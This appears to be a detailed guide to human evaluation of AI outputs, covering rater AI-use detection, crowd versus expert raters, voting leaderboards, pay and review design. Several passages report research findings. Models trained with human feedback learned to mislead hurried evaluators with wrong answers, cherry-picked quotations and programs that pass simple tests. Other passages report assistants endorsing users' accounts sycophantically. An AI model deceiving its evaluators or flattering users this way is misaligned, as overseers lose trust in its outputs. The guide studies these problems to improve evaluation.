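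The same researchers had far fewer false alarms when they generated AI answers to the survey questions in advance and looked for close matches. At the strictest setting, this method flagged under 0.5% of the 2021 answers but only 2% to 3% of answers from later surveys, so it may miss many AI-written answers. Newer tools may do better. NORC, an American survey organisation, claims that over 99% of the answers its detector flags are AI-written, but that tool also works only on open-ended answers.

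### Detecting copied choices

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for detecting AI use in ratings that contain no text. The researchers have a chatbot judge the same items, then test whether each rater agrees with other raters in ways that the chatbot's verdicts cannot explain.

Suppose the chatbot picked B in 100 comparisons, and other raters picked B in 60 of them and A in 40. An honest rater with the same 60–40 split might match another rater on 80% of these items. If the team compares the honest rater's choice on one item with the other rater's choice on a different item, the choices match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The honest rater's score is the difference, 80 − 52 = 28 points. A rater who copies the chatbot always picks B, so they match the other rater 60% of the time whether the items are the same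 or different, and they score zero.

The researchers tested this on preferences between model responses, replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheaters, including ones who copied GPT-4 throughout. A randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods. For labels on abusive comments, the best older method did almost as well as the new one.

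Some real raters still scored below the average cheater. A conscientious rater whose judgement closely matches the chatbot's would also score near zero. The method works best if the team uses the same model as the cheaters, and it needs many ratings per person (about 180 in the preference data). A rater who consults a chatbot on a few hard items, as most of the workers in the chat histories did, would be much harder to find. The team should read a rater's work before acting on a low score, as it should with low scores on gold items.

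### Vetting workers and watching them work

Since a few people account for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs about each worker across many studies. The researchers identified the heaviest users in hindsight and from private chat histories, so a real vetting system would catch fewer of them. A single research team sees too little of each worker to vet them this way, so its main way to reduce AI use is to choose where it recruits. Xu and Malkin found about ten times as much suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific, even though they set the same entry requirements on both.

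Xu and Malkin also suggest recording raters' screens and using browsers that block other programs, like those some universities use for exams. They did not test either method, and a rater can get around both by using AI on a phone.

Watching raters work costs more but could show whether the unsupervised ratings are sound. The health team could collect 100 of its 1,000 comparisons on video calls, with raters randomly assigned to the calls, and compare B's win rate in those with its win rate in the other 900. The standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. If copying had raised B's win rate from 50% to 60.5%, the difference would be large enough to notice, but a rise to 53% would be too small.

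## Crowd workers, in-house raters and domain experts

The health team makes two separate choices when it picks raters. It can recruit people through an open platform for a short task, or take on raters whom it trains and keeps. Either way, it can pick lay people or people with medical training. Writers often merge these choices into one between "the crowd" and "experts", but all four combinations exist:

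| | Lay raters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open platform | Prolific workers who rate 20 answers each | Pharmacists whom the team finds on a freelance site and pays for a week |
| In-house | Contractors without medical training who rate answers all year | A doctor on the team's staff |

Training, feedback and better pay may help raters who skim the answers or misread the rubric. But if careful raters lack subject knowledge, for example that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the team needs to give them a reference sheet or use other raters.

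Some websites also let volunteers vote on model responses. Leaving knowledge aside, the three arrangements compare roughly like this:

| | Open platform | In-house | Public voting site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | A payment per task or hour, plus the platform's fee | Wages, training and management, even in weeks with little to rate | Almost nothing per vote, if the site is popular |
| Speed | Often a few days | Slow to set up, then quick for each new version | Depends on how many people visit |
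| Number of raters | Dozens or hundreds | Usually a handful, sometimes dozens | Thousands |
| Training | Practice items and a short test | Workshops and feedback over months | None |
| Confidentiality | Strangers see unreleased responses | Contracts and the team's own computers protect them | The public sees the responses, though not which model wrote them |
| Independence | Raters have no stake in the result | Raters depend on the company whose product they judge | Voters have no stake, but the site may have commercial interests |

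### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated two sets of short stories written for the same 200 prompts, one by people and the other by GPT-2, an early language model that often strayed off topic. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and approval rates above 90%.

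Each cell gives the average for the human stories, then for GPT-2's:

| | Workers who saw one kind of story | Workers who saw both kinds side by side | Teachers, who rated the two kinds a week apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46 to 3.71; 3.44 | 3.49; 2.70 | 3.82; 2.54 |
| Coherence | 3.92 to 4.11; 3.82 | 3.83; 3.39 | 4.38; 3.73 |
| Likability | 3.37 to 3.73; 3.42 | 3.48; 2.99 | 3.69; 2.96 |
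| Grammar | 3.86 to 4.00; 3.94 | 3.83; 3.82 | 4.50; 4.56 |

(The ranges in the first column come from running the task on three days, with new workers each time.)

Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2 stories or only human-written stories gave the two kinds about the same scores. Teachers rated the human-written stories first and scored the GPT-2 stories 1.28 points lower for relevance, even though nobody had told them that a machine wrote the second set.

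The teachers' knowledge may not fully explain this, because workers who saw both stories together also scored GPT-2 lower, by 0.79 points for relevance. Much of the first group's failure therefore came from having nothing to compare the stories with. The teachers also had more practice. They each rated all 400 stories and said they needed 10 to 20 to settle their standards, while most workers rated only one or two. The experiment cannot separate the effects of knowledge and practice, and lay raters who had scored all 400 stories might also have noticed the difference.

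Some crowd workers in a study by Karpinska and colleagues hardly read the stories they rated. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The platform's figure was too high because workers accept several tasks at once and do them in turn. When the researchers dropped every worker with a median under 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of their ratings. Teams that use timing records should therefore calculate the time between submissions themselves.

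The teachers agreed little on coherence, with an alpha of only 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. Two of them met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, and rated them again before the discussion. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After the discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. Teams can rarely hold such discussions with anonymous workers.

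Teachers' ratings cost little more than crowd workers' in this study, with all groups costing between 24 and 44 cents per rating. Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 from Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 from the three teachers, whom the researchers knew, and $262.50 from a second group of teachers hired on Upwork. The Upwork teachers also preferred the human-written stories on everything except grammar.

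*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) later repeated the comparison with other certified teachers, who rated GPT-2's stories and then the human ones. They too preferred the human stories, again except on grammar, so the rating order probably does not explain the original result.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

Machine translation offers a closer comparison. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same texts on the same 0-to-6 scale. Each group rated ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, most by machines and a few by human translators. A separate group of professionals marked every error by type and severity, which gave the researchers a more detailed standard.

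For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation system first, one human translation second and the other seventh. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, and the crowd's top system seventh. The crowd's scores for its top eight spanned only 0.12 points, while the professionals' scores for the lower-rated human translation and the best machine system differed by 0.26.

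The crowd's ranking was much closer to the professionals' for English to German, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in the published scores, compared with 0.33 for Chinese to English. The main disagreement was over a human translation that deliberately avoided literal wording. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation system, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

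The professionals also had the advantage of three ratings per segment, against the crowd's one. The official results of WMT, the annual translation competition that supplied the texts, suggest that knowledgeable raters can produce a worse ranking than lay ones if the design is poor enough. WMT's English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, yet their ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the detailed error counts, against 0.90 for the crowd's. WMT had less than half a rating per segment and rated different documents for different systems.

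Both studies tested models far weaker than current ones. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which probably makes the raters' job harder. Gehrmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that some researchers were already turning to expert raters because generated text had improved. They also cited work on summaries which found that crowd workers struggled to judge usefulness and repetition but could judge other qualities.

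### What newer comparisons found

Later studies mostly find that crowd workers and experts give different ratings, and several also compare AI judges with them. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers did not distinguish between the four qualities they were scoring. On consistency, agreement (alpha) between their median rating and the experts' was −0.35, compared with 0.65 for the AI judge Gemma 3. The crowd's figure probably exaggerates how poorly they did, because the experts gave mostly high scores for consistency, and alpha falls when one answer dominates. On fluency, both the crowd and the AI judges had negative agreement with the experts.

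The codebook study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also included a broader check on 20 texs from each of 14 published papers. Crowd workers' agreement with other human coders averaged an alpha of 0.199, compared with 0.329 for AI models. The AI models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes the largest recent crowd study of this kind. The benchmark tests whether assistants leave users in control, for example by asking clarifying questions and correcting false beliefs. In the preregistered study, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. Agreement (alpha) was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between the AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the workers' average.

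When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers lacked knowledge or spent too little time. But the researchers were not neutral, because they had designed the test and written o3's scoring instructions. The study shows that individual workers' ratings are noisy on these questions, but it had no expert raters, so it leaves open whether experts such as teachers would agree more about whether a response helps a student learn.

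### Empathy: where the crowd is too kind

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with three communication experts. The raters judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions about empathy, such as whether the reply encouraged the person to say more. The questions came from three existing frameworks and one that the researchers introduced.

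On a typical question, two experts agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.58. The crowd and the experts agreed with a median kappa of 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 questions. The experts read one reply, which included the words "we all wish things were different", as dismissing the person's feelings because it treated those feelings as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the other three saw validation, encouragement or understanding.

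Neither training crowd workers nor averaging their ratings closed the gap with the experts. One set of crowd workers had an hour of training and still did worse than the experts, even on a simple question about whether the reply explored the person's feelings. But the crowd did well at judging whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, where its kappa with the experts was 0.70, higher than the kappa between any two experts.

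Averaging does not correct an error that raters share, and under majority voting, adding more raters of the same kind can make the error more likely. Suppose each lay rater has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous drug interaction. A majority of three raters notices it only 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10% of the time.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar blind spot with a current model. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, once in its default style, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two AI judges found that the friend version more often endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist version more often offered another way of seeing the situation.

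Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people on Prolific then looked for these behaviours in a sample of responses. By majority vote, the lay raters identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They also rated the default, friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

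The 60% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%. The trained raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsement, so their labels are an unreliable standard. Endorsement can also be appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated badly. Even so, the result should worry a team whose assistant might become sycophantic, because people may not mark down a response for agreeing with its user.

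It also weakens the case for a common plan to save money, in which lay raters screen the answers and experts read only the ones they flag. The lay raters correctly passed 86% of the cases where both trained raters had found no endorsement. If the health team's raters were equally accurate and 10 of 200 answers were dangerous, they would flag 6 of the 10, along with about 27 safe ones. The clinicians would read 33 answers instead of 200, but would not see 4 of the dangerous ones.

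### When ordinary people are the right raters

Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from some of the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, such as how understood or cared for the person would feel, the crowd's ratings were closer to the support seekers' own than the experts' were. Median agreement with the support seekers (kappa) was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The experts agreed with each other much more than with the support seekers, so their ratings of how the person would feel were fairly reliable but not very valid.

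The researchers suggest that the scores may instead match because both crowd workers and people seeking support rate replies highly out of politeness, even if they perceive them differently. Still, if the health team wants to know whether people will feel that an answer helped them, the best raters are the assistant's own users, and a panel of clinicians is a poor substitute. Crowd workers come second, because they judge answers to somebody else's problem and may differ from the users in age, education or health.

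Expert raters can also have professional preferences that users don't share. A doctor may prefer an answer with careful caveats that a patient finds evasive. The team wants the doctor's view of those caveats when it is judging accuracy, and the patient's when it is measuring satisfaction.

### Votes on public sites

Arena, formerly LMArena, is the best-known site that collects votes from the public. Visitors type a prompt, compare responses from models whose names the site hides, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one player beats the other:

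expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The great advantage is the number of votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, listed the second-placed model in early September 2026 with 72,099 votes and a score of 1505 ± 4. The leader was 2 points ahead, which implies it would win 50.3% of direct contests between the two. The tenth-placed model was at most 15 points behind the leader, so the leader would beat it about 52% of the time. The health team could not detect differences this small with 1,000 ratings.

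The votes have several weaknesses, which more voters won't remove:

- Voters choose themselves, and the site cannot tell whether someone who votes on a medical answer knows any medicine. IT之家 attaches a warning that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not a test of absolute ability.
- Voters have no rubric and little reason to check facts, so a confident or long answer can win, as longer answers did with the lawyers in JudgmentBench.
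- Voters bring their own prompts, and a site full of coding questions and casual chat says little about health advice.
- A developer can gain from trying several versions and publishing only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a margin of ±5, the highest will be about 4 points too high on average, which is twice the gap between first and second place.

A separate concern is that Arena's customers include AI developers, according to IT之家, which also quotes Arena as calling for a neutral third party to test models. Arena started as a university research project, but by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Selling to the companies it ranks gives outsiders a reason to want its votes and methods made public, though it does not prove that Arena favours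 any of them.

A voting site can also recruit experts. *Ideation Arena* (2026) has specialists compare research ideas written by language models. In its biology and physics pilots, four experts per field each made about 50 comparisons, for a total of roughly 200 votes per field. These voters are informed, but small differences are hard to detect with so few votes.

The health team could use a public site to learn whether people generally like its assistant's style, but only after release, because posting B's answers earlier would expose them to competitors. The votes would not show whether the doses were right.

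### Close contact with raters

Much of the case for in-house raters comes from OpenAI's early work on summaries. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI used raters from Scale, an outside company. On the summary task, a researcher and a rater made the same choice only 38% of the time, and two raters did so 46% of the time. Raters had more than two options, so guessing would have produced less than 50% agreement. The trained models wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers considered fairly poor.

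Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed how they worked with raters:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.
2. New raters did paid training, in which they sometimes learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not continue.
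3. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post.
4. Each rater received 10% to 20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show raters where they differed.
5. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

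Raters then agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time on a two-way choice, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 ± 4%). Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

The numbers from the two projects are not directly comparable because the tasks offered different choices and OpenAI changed the models at the same time. It also had no comparison group of raters who worked without the extra contact. Still, the project shows that lay contractors can learn to apply a research team's standard about as consistently as the team does. The raters came from Upwork, Scale and another labelling company, so close contact did not require employing them directly.

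Ongoing feedback from researchers suits prescriptive questions. But if the question is what users like, months of feedback will gradually replace the raters' own opinions with the researchers'.

### Risks of in-house raters

In-house groups are usually small, so one person's habits can decide the result. Suppose five raters each make 200 of the health team's 1,000 comparisons. Four see no difference between the versions and pick B half the time, but the fifth likes long answers and picks B 80% of the time. B then wins 56% of the comparisons, which looks like a clear lead if the team treats them as 1,000 independent votes. With 50 crowd workers making 20 comparisons each, one such rater would raise B's win rate only to 50.6%.

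Professional raters also differ in how strict they are. Of the six translators who marked errors in Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English texts, the most lenient gave penalties 29% below the average and the strictest 26% above it. Each translator rated all ten systems, which kept the comparison between systems fair.

In-house raters can also come to share opinions, because they attend the same workshops, ask questions in the same chat room, and learn which answers their managers prefer. If the managers are wrong about what users want, the raters will all make the same mistake.

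Blinding works less well with in-house raters. Those who have spent months reading version A's answers will probably recognise its phrasing, and may guess that the unfamiliar answer comes from the new version their colleagues hope to release. Some will favour the new version out of loyalty, and others may mark it down because they are used to A. The team should keep release plans from raters and tell them that their jobs do not depend on which version wins.

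The best check is a group of outsiders. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used unscreened raters who had produced none of the model's training data. The health team could send 200 of its 1,000 comparisons to people outside the company. If in-house raters prefer B and outsiders don't, the team should read both groups' reasons before releasing B.

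### Pay and working conditions

People who rate for AI companies often work under conditions that make careful rating difficult. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with median pay and hours who waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour.

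Two of the survey's findings are directly relevant to the quality of ratings. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. These percentages may not apply to all raters, because the survey covers several kinds of data work and unions have an interest in publicising bad conditions. The survey also did not measure the accuracy of ratings.

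Payment per task can reward skimming. Karpinska and colleagues paid workers 20 cents a story, which comes to $14 an hour at about 51 seconds each. A worker who took 70 seconds, as the teachers did on human-written stories, would earn $10.29 an hour, while one who took 13 seconds would earn about $55. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removes the reward for rushing. Hourly pay can instead reward slowness, but new raters on that project had to reach a minimum speed to stay on.

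Specialists earn far more. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The same article describes the work as precarious, even for the most qualified. High turnover hurts the client as well as the worker, because the client loses a calibrated rater each time someone leaves.

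The health team should time a few careful raters, then set a rate that gives people working at that pace a fair wage. It should also pay for training, failed tests and any waiting it causes. Higher pay will not guarantee honest work, since Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in better-paid submissions, but a rate too low for careful reading encourages raters to skip it.

### Matching raters to questions

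Splitting the work by question saves money and improves validity. Suppose a comparison takes 3 minutes and an accuracy rating takes 6, and lay raters earn $15 an hour while clinicians earn $150. If clinicians did all of the 600 comparisons and 400 accuracy ratings, the work would cost $10,500. If lay raters did the comparisons, the total would be $6,450 before platform fees, and the preferences would come from people more like the assistant's users.

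Clinicians who rate outputs need to know the particular subject. A pharmacist may judge drug interactions better than a surgeon. OpenAI's GDPval similarly has professionals judge work from their own occupations. An evaluation with expert raters still needs a rubric, calibration and more than one rater, since physicians often disagreed even on HealthBench's carefully written criteria.

| Question | Raters | Reason |
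| --- | --- | --- |
| Would the person asking be satisfied with this answer? | The assistant's users, or crowd workers who resemble them | Their reaction is what the team wants to measure. Kumar and colleagues found that crowd ratings were often closer than expert ones to those of people seeking support. |
| Is the medical advice correct and safe? | Clinicians, whether freelance or in-house | Lay raters can all miss the same error, and adding more of them does not help. |
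| Does the answer follow the team's rules on tone, length and referrals? | In-house lay raters, with a sample checked by outsiders | Raters need practice and feedback to apply the rules, but little medical knowledge. Stiennon and colleagues showed that contractors can learn a team's standard. |
| Does the assistant endorse people's mistaken beliefs? | Clinicians or counsellors with training in what to look for | Lay raters missed 40% of the clear cases in Chi and colleagues' study and found the responses equally helpful. |
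| Which of several released assistants do people like best in general? | Volunteers on a public voting site | Small differences take tens of thousands of votes to detect, and released models have no secrets to protect. |

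## Quick ratings and careful review

In 100 hours, raters can make 2,000 judgements of 3 minutes each or 200 of 30 minutes each. Three minutes may be enough for someone to say which of two health answers they prefer, but a clinician who looks up every dose and checks for missing warnings could easily need 30.

The quick judgements give a more precise result. If raters judge independently and are evenly split, the standard error of a win rate is 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 judgements and 3.5 points with 200. Quick judgements also usually arrive sooner. A hundred crowd workers can each give an hour on the same afternoon, while four clinicians with five spare hours a week each would need five weeks to give the same 100 hours. Even short tasks can take a while to organise. For *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models grasp implied meaning, students spent about a minute on each item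 and about an hour each in total, but collecting their ratings took 12 days. Settling the final labels took another 8 hours over 3 days.

However, more judgements reduce only random error, not the errors that hurried raters share.

### How quick ratings can reverse a ranking

Suppose version A gives wrong advice in 10% of its answers and version B in 20%, but B's errors are harder to spot:

| | Version A | Version B |
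| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with an error | 10% | 20% |
| Share of errors that quick raters catch | 50% | 20% |
| Answers that appear to have an error | 5% | 4% |

B makes twice as many errors as A but looks slightly safer in quick ratings. With 1,000 quick judgements of each version, B would come out ahead about 85% of the time, and with 10,000, almost every time. If careful reviewers catch every error, A would come out ahead about 97% of the time with 100 judgements of each version.

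Quick ratings would still rank the versions correctly if raters missed the same share of errors in both. If they caught half of each version's errors, A would appear to err in 5% of answers and B in 10%. B would look safer only if raters were less than half as likely to catch its errors as A's. The team therefore needs to know whether one version's errors are harder to spot, and several experiments show how that can happen.

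### Confident answers, long answers and trained persuasion

Raters can miss factual errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The workers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers in the models' normal style, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

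The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a neutral standard. But plain inattention probably doesn't explain the workers' errors. In a companion experiment, similar recruits correctly marked down an answer to the wrong question over 97% of the time.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves, which gives a firmer standard. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual or language mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The published Elo scores imply these win rates:

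| | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer against an equally long one with several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against a longer one with several major errors | 42% | 69% |

The crowd workers slightly preferred the longer answer, even though it contained major errors. Asking them to judge accuracy separately hardly helped. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, so even fairly quick raters can notice glaring errors. The experts were also better educated (all had at least a master's degree) and made only 200 comparisons, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone.

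A model can also learn to mislead hurried raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. Some evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which takes over 10 minutes to read. Others had 10 minutes to judge a computer program.

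| What evaluators judged | Wrong outputs they approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers, from a model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, from a model trained on votes from Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from a model trained to pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators caught 59.0% of wrong answers before training and 34.9% afterwards, so a model that made as many errors as before would have appeared to make 41% fewer. These evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's (558 seconds against 540). They usually tested a program on a few simple inputs, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests.

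This is the most worrying result for the health team, because B may have learned from the same kind of quick ratings that the team wants to use to evaluate it. Wen and colleagues gave every group a time limit, so they didn't show that more time would have solved the problem. But the correct answers to the reading questions came from people without a limit, so those questions were at least answerable.

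All three experiments used models that are now obsolete, but raters still miss problems, as Chi and colleagues found with GPT-5.6. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested annotations of ten tables. When spotting a mistake required them to understand the annotation rules, their accuracy was only 31%.

Accuracy there had almost no correlation with the time a person spent (below 0.04). A fuller statistical analysis found that slower people were more accurate and left fewer mistakes in place, but also wrongly changed more entries that were already right. People chose their own pace, so neither result shows what would happen if a team gave everyone more time. A rater who doesn't know that a dose is suspicious may gain little from looking at it for ten more minutes, but should gain a lot from using that time to look it up.

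### GDPval: almost two hours per comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented example of slow evaluation. It uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, experts from that occupation received the request, the reference files and unlabelled work by models and professionals. They ranked the work and explained their choices in writing.

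Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, while a professional took 404 minutes to do it. At median wages, each of these first reviews cost $86. OpenAI had three graders judge each of three outputs on 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes each, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The real total was probably lower, since an expert who has already studied a task's files should grade the next output faster.

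The experts still disagreed often. The researchers scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Two graders choosing wins and losses at random would reach 50%, or 56% if they also chose ties a third of the time. When other experts looked again at tasks GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better in 23% of their ratings.

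That second review also measured how bad the failures were. About 29% of the ratings of the model's work were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". A win rate alone would have counted a slightly dull report and a dangerous diagnosis as the same loss. The health team should also ask its clinicians how bad each losing answer is.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Agreement was lower on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because the grader was built on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own outputs. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as not reliable enough to replace experts.

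The ICLR 2026 version of the paper keeps the same grading times and agreement figures and adds a breakdown of the experts' written reasons. Newer models mostly lack comparable expert results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, GDPval-AA, which grades automatically because expert grading is slow and expensive, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which used GDPval tasks to compare the value of AI work with the energy it takes, relied on an AI judge that matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

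### Reading times, written reasons and source checks

A team that can't spend 30 minutes on each answer can try to make quick raters more careful. The simplest way is to set a minimum reading time. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting, but reading two 100-word answers takes 40 seconds even at 300 words a minute. A longer minimum would give raters time to read, though Huang and colleagues' survey found that many workers do other things during enforced waits. The union survey of data workers found that some raters also feel pushed to work too fast, so a generous time estimate may do more good than a timer.

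Fast raters are hard to judge from timing alone. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words a minute and leaves no time to think about the scores. The researchers kept one very fast rater, partly because that person's pace stayed steady. A steady pace makes growing fatigue less likely, but it doesn't rule out skimming from the start. The researchers also recalculated the result with each rater left out in turn, a more useful check that the health team could do in minutes.

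The rating form also affects how long people take and what they find. In *Pearmut* (2026), ten bilingual raters used two interfaces to mark translation errors. They took 145 seconds per item with one and 124 with the other, and marked more errors with the slower one for all three models. The margins of error overlap, and nobody checked whether the extra errors were real.

Some designs save time without an obvious loss of quality. Lawyers in JudgmentBench compared answers in less than half the time they took to score one with a rubric. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), translation raters worked faster per segment when they saw two systems' outputs together instead of one. Adding a third output saved no more time but gave the lowest disagreement. If the health team had a version C, showing all three answers together would be worth trying.

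Written reasons also take time. If typing a reason takes a minute, raters can make 1,500 judgements in 100 hours instead of 2,000, or about 1,850 if they give reasons for a random quarter of them. Reasons are most clearly useful for diagnosing what went wrong in an output. From the reasons in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 left out required content in 5.4% of its outputs and made factual errors in 2.2%. These figures include only what graders chose to mention, so they could understate errors that are hard to notice or explain. Having to give a reason might also lead raters to put more weight on differences that are easy to describe, such as a missing section.

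Checking sources should help most with medical accuracy, but giving raters the source isn't enough. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study often missed answers that misrepresented the text in the request, even though they could see that text. Wen and colleagues found that a trained model would pick misleading quotations to support a wrong answer, which could fool evaluators who checked the passage. The health team should therefore have raters find the relevant line of the clinical guidance themselves and paste it in before they accept a dose.

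The team can measure whether the source check works by planting errors in answers. Suppose raters review 100 faulty answers with the ordinary form and 100 with the source check, assigned at random. If they catch 30 with the ordinary form and 60 with the source check, the gain is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Raters should also review sound answers with both forms, to show whether the check causes false alarms. Planting errors in answers from both A and B would also show whether raters catch one version's errors less often. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

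### A quick first pass, then careful review of a sample

The team can also combine the two speeds. In the screening plan from the previous section, clinicians never see the errors that lay raters miss. The remedy is to have clinicians also read a random sample of the answers nobody flagged. The estimated error rate is then:

share flagged × share of flags that are right + share not flagged × error rate in the unflagged sample

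Take the two versions from the earlier example. Quick raters judge 1,000 answers from each, and flag 50 of A's and 40 of B's. Suppose for simplicity that every flag is right. Clinicians then review 100 unflagged answers from each version and find errors in 5 of A's and 17 of B's:

A: 5% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.8%

B: 4% + 0.96 × 17% = 20.3%

The ranking is correct again. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 if the clinicians had reviewed 100 random answers from each version without a first pass.

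Whether that improvement is worth the 100 hours of quick rating depends on pay. If all raters cost the same, the team would do better to spend those hours on careful review, which would cut the standard error to 3.5 points. But at the earlier rates of $15 an hour for lay raters and $150 for clinicians, the first pass costs $1,500, which would pay for only ten more hours of clinicians' time and give a standard error of 4.8 points. The first pass by lay raters is then a better use of the money, even though they miss most of B's errors, and more so if the team wants their preferences anyway.

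### AI critiques for raters

An AI model can read an answer first and give the rater its verdict, its reasons or a list of suspected errors, which can save a lot of time. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), an AI model annotated each file and people then checked it in about 3 minutes. The whole job took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 by hand. The time saved doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the checkers missed.

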